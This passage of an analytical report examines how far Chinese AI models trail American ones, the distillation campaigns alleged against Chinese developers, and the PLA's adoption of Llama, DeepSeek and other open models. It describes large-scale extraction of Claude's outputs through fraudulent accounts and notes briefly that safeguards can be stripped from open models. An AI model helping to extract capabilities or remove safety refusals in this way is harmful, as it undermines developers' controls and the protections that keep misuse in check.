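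Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3 with further training, followed on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The improvement over K3 was uneven. The score on a test of command-line work rose from 13 to 67 per cent, but the score on a set of research-level physics problems rose only from 23 to 25 (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

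Four days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60 per cent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while the Chinese model K3.1 Pro fell to 46. GPT-6 Astra went from 2 points behind K3.1 Pro to 11 points ahead. The new version also contains more science and harder questions, so K3.1 Pro's drop does not prove that Moonshot had trained it for the public tests. It does confirm that models with similar scores on one set of tasks can have very different scores on another. K3.1 Pro still had the best score of any model on the command-line test.

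In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's earlier index and found that open models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, 177 days behind. Those figures rest on a newer Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On Artificial Analysis's main index, K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

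The lag has therefore probably shortened since the spring, at least for coding and agent tasks. A lag of three months is plausible for those tasks, but the results on private and scientific tests suggest a longer one elsewhere. Much of the recent progress may depend on distillation from American models, in which case progress could slow if American companies got better at preventing distillation.

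### Whether a lead in AI grows by itself

These lags are a poor guide to future ones if Anthropic is right that a lead in AI widens by itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire suggested that the American lead might already be widening this way, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models.

The best evidence for this comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.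 The redactions make the estimate hard to check. They also show that companies no longer publish everything they learn, which weakens Dotterrer's argument that ideas flow freely.

If AI speeds up research, the American lead lengthens only if Chinese companies get less of the speed-up. Those companies have capable models of their own to help with research. K3 matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and scaling01 notes that making this code faster makes research experiments cheaper. Chinese companies also know which research directions have already worked. A shortage of compute is a bigger obstacle for them. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and a company that short of chips probably can't run many AI models as researchers either.

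The evidence so far does not settle whether the American lead is compounding. If it were compounding strongly, the gap between released models should have grown during 2026, but on most measures it shrank. Up to the summer, the frontier on Epoch AI's index was also rising in a straight line, with no sign of a further speed-up. However, METR's estimate concerns October, and the effect would appear first in models that companies use internally. scaling01's trend lines for individual companies are mixed. Even without Mythos, Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year, more than any Chinese company, but Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, was gaining 16, more than OpenAI's 14.

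A lead can also grow in size while staying the same length. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In a second report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The advantage in task length from a lag of L months, when horizons double every D months, is

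ratio = 2^(L / D)

If the follower is seven months behind and horizons double every seven months, the leader's models can do tasks twice as long as the follower's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same lag means the leader's models can do tasks about 3.8 times as long (2^(7 / 3.6)). METR found that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks. A rival seven months behind would be at 13.5 hours at the slower pace and about 7 hours at the faster one.

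This calculation assumes that both sides follow the same curve, with the rival seven months behind. The leader has a larger advantage during the window, but the window does not get longer, because the rival still reaches each level seven months late. The ratio also applies to the length of software tasks, and there is no reason to think that a model with four times the time horizon makes an army four times as effective.

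The gap widens if the leader speeds up and the follower does not. If the gap again starts at seven months, but the leader's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the follower's every seven, the follower needs 13.6 months to reach the leader's present level. After a year, the leader's models can do tasks almost 12 times as long as the follower's can, and the follower is at the level the leader reached nearly 13 months earlier. That lead would be within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, without any tightening of policy.

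If the true lag has instead fallen to about three months, as Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro suggests, the ratio at the faster pace is only 1.8, slightly below the ratio that a seven-month lag produced when horizons doubled every seven months. On these numbers, China would have halved its lag but gained very little in relative capability, because the frontier was moving about twice as fast.

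## Distillation: training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones

Scharre thinks Chinese models follow American ones so closely partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, GPT and Gemini on a very large scale. If those developers depend on American models, American companies could lengthen the lag by shutting them out, but this would change little if the lag is short mainly for other reasons.

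### How distillation works

Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to shrink their own models rather than copy a competitor's. Their large models were accurate but needed too much computing power to run for many users, so they trained a small model to be nearly as good.

A model that classifies images gives a probability to every possible label. For a photo of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one. These numbers hold information about which things resemble each other, which the correct label alone does not. But they are often too small to affect the student's training, so Hinton and his colleagues first made the probabilities more even. If the model gives label i a score of z_i, the label's probability is

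q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 8 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 per cent. At a temperature of 4 they are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the student can learn from all three.

Training then adjusts the student to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

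loss = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q′)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which is smallest when q matches p. In the first term, p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's, both at the higher temperature, so this term trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. In the second term, y puts all the probability on the correct label and q′ is the student's prediction at a temperature of 1, so this term trains the student to predict the correct label. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and results were best when the second had much less weight than the first. The first term is multiplied by T² because raising the temperature weakens its effect on training by about that factor.

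When Hinton and colleagues tested models on handwritten digits, a large model made 67 errors and a small model with ordinary training made 146. A small model that also learned from the large one's probabilities made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student model this way. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities of "3" that the large model gave to other digits.

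A company that pays for access to a commercial language model usually gets only text. It sees which words the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were. The developer therefore collects questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. The loss becomes

loss = −Σ_t log q(x_t | question, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where x_t is the t-th word or word fragment of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives it after the question and the answer so far. This is the same loss that developers use to train a model on human writing, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article from February 2026, calls today's distillation a kind of synthetic data. A teacher can also grade the student's work or invent tasks for it to practise on.

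How much a student model gains depends on what the teacher model's answers contain and on how good the student already is. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open-weight Llama model that could solve under 1 per cent of a set of school-level maths problems. Training on questions and bare answers raised this to 3 per cent, while training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised it to 52 to 55 per cent. On a harder set of problems, the student reached 11 per cent with bare answers and only 12 to 16 per cent with worked solutions.

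### Copying o1 in ten weeks

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how, by 22 November, a team mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had used o1's outputs to train Chinese models.

In the first of two experiments, they trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 on tens of thousands of o1's worked solutions. The student then solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The paper's full title says that the student surpassed o1-preview, a version of o1 that had solved 12. However, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was a different version, o1-mini. That model solved 21 of the problems, well ahead of the student.

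The second experiment tested whether training on mathematics would help with anything else. The team selected about 5,000 of o1's answers that showed the model checking and correcting its own reasoning, and had another OpenAI model translate them into Chinese. The team then trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages. Three experts scored the model's answers to 100 open-ended questions before and after this training. The average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other.

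Ten thousand examples were enough to train the student model to work through problems at length, but they did not supply knowledge it lacked. Its factual accuracy fell from 10.6 to 10.4 per cent on one test, from 47.1 to 45.8 on another and from 69.1 to 62.7 on a third. Its answers sometimes described using a search engine, which it had not done, and included made-up results. Its score on one of three safety tests also fell, from 92 to 86.5 per cent.

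### The size of the campaigns

The American accusations concern companies that, unlike the Shanghai team, did not publish what they did. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter of 10 June, which Reuters described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it accused Alibaba of generating over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

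| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accusation | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Agentic work, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | Agentic work, software engineering |

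When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start copying a model almost as soon as it is on sale, whereas China began work on a stealth fighter about fifteen years after the F-117 entered service.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, as the think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched individual staff, so the attributions are probably right. The totals are harder to interpret, because one agentic task can involve dozens of exchanges and some of the traffic may have come from programmers using Claude for their ordinary work. The totals also don't predict which company has the best model.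 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model of the summer, though by Anthropic's count Moonshot had made far fewer exchanges than MiniMax or Alibaba.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse the four companies in the table, plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

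The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes the agencies' cautious wording about Beijing. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying Beijing directed them.

Some details of the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the list still cannot show how DeepSeek built the original R1, which caused such alarm.

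There is a similar problem with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies repeated the charge in September. But Fable 5 appeared in June, only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, and the Shanghai experiments show that a modest number can help. It is almost certainly too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected that there was no evidence for the claim, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations.

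Reuters journalists looked for evidence in China by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 17 November 2026). In one paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

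GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then. The papers are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek got so close to the frontier, because a team that trains a small model on an old teacher is trying to save money. Beijing also seems interested in saving money, since the government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers and do not instruct anyone to distil American models.

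### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told American counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no commitments.

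The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and says frontier developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address.

### How much of the catching up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

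Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, took a position closer to theirs in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* on 22 April 2026. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and that they get at least some benefit, but she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so closely. She testified before Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba and before the advisory. Those disclosures make the practice look bigger than it did in April, but they do not measure how much the resulting models improved.

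One of Toner's reasons is that China has other ways to learn. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing secrets, largely about the company's AI chips. Toner notes that a valuable training method may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers carry these ideas with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the companies with the most compute produce most notable innovations, and that others keep up by replicating them. They can do so without querying the leader's model.

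The best evidence that distillation matters a lot comes from ByteDance, which reportedly refused to do it. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, is said to have forbidden his researchers in 2023 to distil competitors' models and to have accepted that progress would be slower. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, notes that several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance, all of them among those that Anthropic accused of distillation. ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot or MiniMax, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain this. But this is one company, and the story rests on a report by *The Information*. ByteDance may also have fallen behind for other reasons, such as poorer research decisions.

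SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index shows the Chinese models about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025, and about 9 behind in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened while those campaigns were under way. This timing suggests that the campaigns did not drive most of the catching up. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and without the campaigns the gap might have widened further. SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

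On balance, Toner's view fits the evidence better than the official's. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies time on particular skills, above all coding and agentic work, which most of the campaigns targeted. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a researcher's essay from June 2026, similarly argues that outputs from frontier models are an excellent starting point for training a model to reason, but that losing access to them would not do Chinese developers massive harm. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

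### What distillation cannot transfer

Distillation does not give a developer the teacher model's parameters. Toner stresses that it can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but is not a way to steal an entire one. The developer still needs a good model to start from and the compute to train and run it. The resulting model also lacks the teacher's built-in refusals to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons unless the developer chooses to reproduce them.

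Skill at long tasks is harder to copy than skill at short ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that frontier models now get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. A student model that only imitates the results learns mostly from steps that went well, so when it makes a mistake, it faces a situation its examples did not cover.

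Suppose a student model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and never recovers. It completes 95 per cent of five-step tasks (0.99^5) but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks (0.99^100). A teacher that makes as many mistakes but recovers from nine in ten completes 99.5 per cent of the short tasks and 90 per cent of the long ones. The two look almost equal on a benchmark of short questions, but the difference would matter a great deal in a long cyber operation or in planning a campaign.

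Chinese developers can get round this weakness by distilling first and then doing reinforcement learning themselves. Some of the requests Anthropic detected had Claude grade answers for that reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on a test of command-line work also shows that Chinese models can do well at more than short questions.

Another limit is that distillation alone cannot produce a capability before some teacher has it, so it can shorten the copying lag but cannot give the follower the lead. Huang and colleagues go further and warn that a student cannot surpass its teacher, which is too strong as a general rule because a developer can combine several teachers and add training of its own. Distillation also requires a teacher that the follower can query, so it offers no way to copy a model that its developer keeps for internal or government use.

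### The crackdown of autumn 2026

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American developers to improve detection, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a student model trained on them, but The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. Hiding the teacher model's reasoning is less drastic but only partly effective. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but they still learned something.

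By early December, the defences seemed to be having some effect. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese companies were turning to Google after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down in recent months. Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, adds that Google is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Companies would be unlikely to switch if access to Claude and GPT were as easy as before. But as long as they can still distil one leading American developer's models, the crackdown mainly changes which models they copy.

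If Google shuts Chinese companies out too, they can still learn from open-weight models. In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the best of these are now strong enough to serve as teachers and may be easier to distil from, because developers can modify them. A developer that runs the teacher on its own computers can also see the full probabilities, as in the 2015 method. This would help weaker Chinese companies catch up with Moonshot much more than it would help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic.

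The size of the gap in 2027 should show more clearly how much distillation matters, though not immediately, because the next few Chinese models will still be trained partly on data from before the crackdown. If the gap then stays the same even though all three American companies have closed off access, the American official was probably wrong about the main reason. We will learn very little from an unchanged gap if Chinese companies are still distilling Gemini.

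A wider gap would be ambiguous as well, because the United States also tightened its chip restrictions in November, and American companies may be speeding up for other reasons. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be more informative. Chip restrictions and faster American progress affect both ByteDance and Moonshot, but if ByteDance really does not distil, losing access to American models should affect only Moonshot. If Moonshot and the other accused companies lose ground to ByteDance, mostly in coding and agentic work, distillation was probably an important part of their success.

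## The Chinese military's use of open-weight models, from Llama to DeepSeek

To distil a closed American model, a developer has to query it, and the American company can cut off access. An open-weight model only has to be downloaded once. The user can then retrain it and run it on a network with no internet connection, which suits secret work. The best-known military example is ChatBIT, a chatbot that researchers with ties to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) made from Meta's Llama. Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang brought it to wide attention on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

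### How researchers built ChatBIT

Six researchers had described ChatBIT that June in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper in a Chinese defence journal. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. The only funding they listed was a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation, so this may have been a fairly small academic project.

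The researchers almost certainly used the first Llama, though accounts differ. They wrote "LLaMA-13B", which is how Meta spelled the first version. Pomfret and Pang named the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when only the first Llama existed. Another copy of the Reuters text, in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "Llama 13B" instead. A Singaporean commentary, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), gives Llama 2. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, also calls the model Llama 2 in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), but the details he gives, one trillion tokens of training text and a paper from February 2023, fit only the first. The researchers' paper came out 16 months after the first Llama's release.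 If they used Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, the gap was 11 months.

The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and retrained Llama on them to answer questions about military matters and help analyse intelligence from public sources. Cheung cites their paper in his account of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of retraining. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers. Ordinary retraining adjusts every number in a matrix W, while LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

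W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. LoRA therefore trains only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. Many of the matrices in the 13-billion-parameter Llama have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. With r = 8, a common choice, LoRA trains 81,920 numbers for each of these matrices, about 0.3 per cent as many, so a university laboratory can afford the training.

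Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because retraining a model takes far less data than training one from scratch, as the Shanghai team's copy of o1 showed. But that copy gained no new knowledge, and Pineau was right to doubt that ChatBIT had gained much.

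### The 90 per cent figure

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the figure belongs to Vicuna-13B, another retrained version of Llama, and that ChatBIT's developers had compared their model with Vicuna. The comparison with GPT-4 is wrong even for Vicuna, which nobody had shown to come close to GPT-4. In March 2023 Vicuna's developers, an American academic group, used GPT-4 to mark answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna earned a little over 90 per cent of the marks that ChatGPT did. ChatGPT was then running on the older GPT-3.5.

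ChatBIT's results were modest. Zhang and colleagues scored it with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. These measures are a poor guide to whether an answer is true. If the reference answer is "the radar has a range of 400 kilometres", the wrong answer "the radar has a range of 40 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words, while the correct answer "it can detect aircraft 400 kilometres away" matches only two.

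Cheung also describes two sample questions. ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese method for rating weapons more fully than Vicuna did. This is weak evidence because there are only two examples and the developers chose them. An analyst could also have found the first answer on the laboratory's website.

### Meta's licence

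Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms ban use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things. Cheung notes that Meta originally released Llama for research and non-commercial use.

Meta had almost no means of enforcing any of this. It cannot see who is running a downloaded copy of Llama or take the copy back, whereas Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. The first Llama had also leaked in March 2023, so users could get it without Meta's approval. A lawsuit against a PLA institute would have had little chance in a Chinese court.

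On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had probably constrained American agencies, which are used to complying with licences, more than it constrained the PLA.

### What ChatBIT proves

The case shows that researchers at PLA institutes could retrain an American model for military work and publish the results without Meta's permission, but not that the PLA gained a useful capability. The researchers described strategic planning and command decisions as future uses and did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities.

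ChatBIT was also well behind the frontier. By June 2024 Meta had released two newer generations of Llama, and OpenAI had been selling access to the much stronger GPT-4 for over a year. Anyone could have had the weights within days of the leak, so the copying lag for this model, L in the formula for the window of advantage, was close to zero rather than 16 months. Most of that time presumably went on collecting data, retraining, testing and publishing, and fielding had not visibly begun.

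Other experiments used Llama for tasks closer to combat. Cheung describes a simulation by the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming an enemy radar while a second program reacted to the enemy's manoeuvres. Adding Llama raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in work on simulated troops for training exercises.

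Chinese open models were already an alternative to Llama when the ChatBIT paper appeared. Seven months earlier, in November 2023, DataExa, a Chinese contractor that says it works for PLA theatre commands, advertised a "military large model". Video of it showed an intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future. Haver also describes a December 2024 patent application by Geng, one of ChatBIT's developers, for software that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application mentions Llama and the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

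### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the first PLA or defence-industry procurement document Haver found that mentions the company's models dates from February. By late May there were over 150 references, far more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. Some were repeat mentions of the same document, so the number of separate purchases was lower.

Later counts are smaller but cover distinct documents. A Reuters review carried by TechCentral in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts.

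*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives specific examples. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information from documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for one system to control groups of unmanned vehicles and another to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

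By 2026 the PLA was asking for a wider choice of Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes notices that two US House committees had collected. In one from May, the PLA asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models to run on a military network with no internet access. In another, it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

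| Source | Evidence | Period | Models or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | Over 150 references in procurement records, including repeats | February to May 2025 | DeepSeek |
| TechCentral | 13 tenders | 2025 | DeepSeek in 12, Qwen in 1 |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of procurement documents | Six months to October 2025 | DeepSeek |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Selected examples from thousands of AI-related documents | Three years to April 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen and others |
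| IANS | Five notices described individually | October 2024 to July 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, GLM |

These counts cannot be added because the same notice may appear in several. McFaul and Bresnick quote a March 2025 request for a cyber range (a network for practising attacks and defence) in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. If both belong to one project, the PLA was still trying to buy the system more than a year after it first asked.

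The numbers are also tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement site posts every day. But the notices probably understate the use of open-weight models, because a unit with suitable computers can download one without buying anything. Classified purchases don't appear on the site either.

### From request to use

CSET's largest study of these documents, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests it analysed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and many were probably for trials. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and could not tell whether the projects had produced anything that worked. The documents have since gone offline, so the findings are hard to check.

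Those deadlines give a rough estimate of how long the PLA takes to field a tool. If a unit asks for a tool one month after a model's release and the contractor delivers in three to six months, the unit has it four to seven months after the release. That is much faster than ChatBIT. The estimate assumes that the contractor delivers on time and the tool works, and it applies more to document analysis than to drones or command systems.

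A contractor that already has a working product can adopt a new model more quickly. TRS, a Chinese data company, built its language model on an earlier DeepSeek model in April 2024. In March 2025, less than two months after R1's release, it announced that it had added R1. TRS lists "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities among the customers for its intelligence model. Haver considers this a sign that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but warns that companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

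Some other evidence points to use beyond the purchase stage. Cheung and Lau report that pilots of some systems were under way in 2025, and that a senior engineer at an AVIC fighter-design institute said his team was using DeepSeek. Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, published a paper in 2025 about military source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters found this paper in a review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The same review describes an Academy of Military Sciences experiment that ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware, but in simulated naval operations.

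None of this shows that the PLA has used these models in combat or in a live cyberattack. According to IANS, the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They did report, with "moderate confidence", that repeated visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit pointed to a channel between the company and the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The American military, by contrast, has used language models to help plan strikes in a war.

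Some of the more striking claims deserve little weight. Norinco presented an autonomous support vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, so its engineers can hardly have designed the vehicle around that model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That is over 200 a second, which suggests conventional simulation software did most of the assessment.

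In articles that Cheung and Lau cite, some PLA specialists warn that R1 is too big for small drones and that V3, another DeepSeek model, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others worry about leaks, manipulated models and decisions that no officer can explain. If commanders share these concerns, testing could take much longer than the three to six months in the contracts.

### Whether to restrict open release

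Cheung thinks ChatBIT shows the need for stronger oversight of open models. His strongest point is that nobody can enforce a licence after release, so any effective control has to come before it. Developers can't enforce a model's built-in refusals after release either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warned that users can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

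But withholding a model denies the PLA nothing if it can download an equally good one. On Raschka's December 2026 figures, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the PLA could already use, so keeping Ergo's weights secret would have denied the PLA very little. Publishing the weights of the best closed American models, however, would save the PLA the roughly three months by which Kimi trails them, and more in fields where the Chinese lag is longer.

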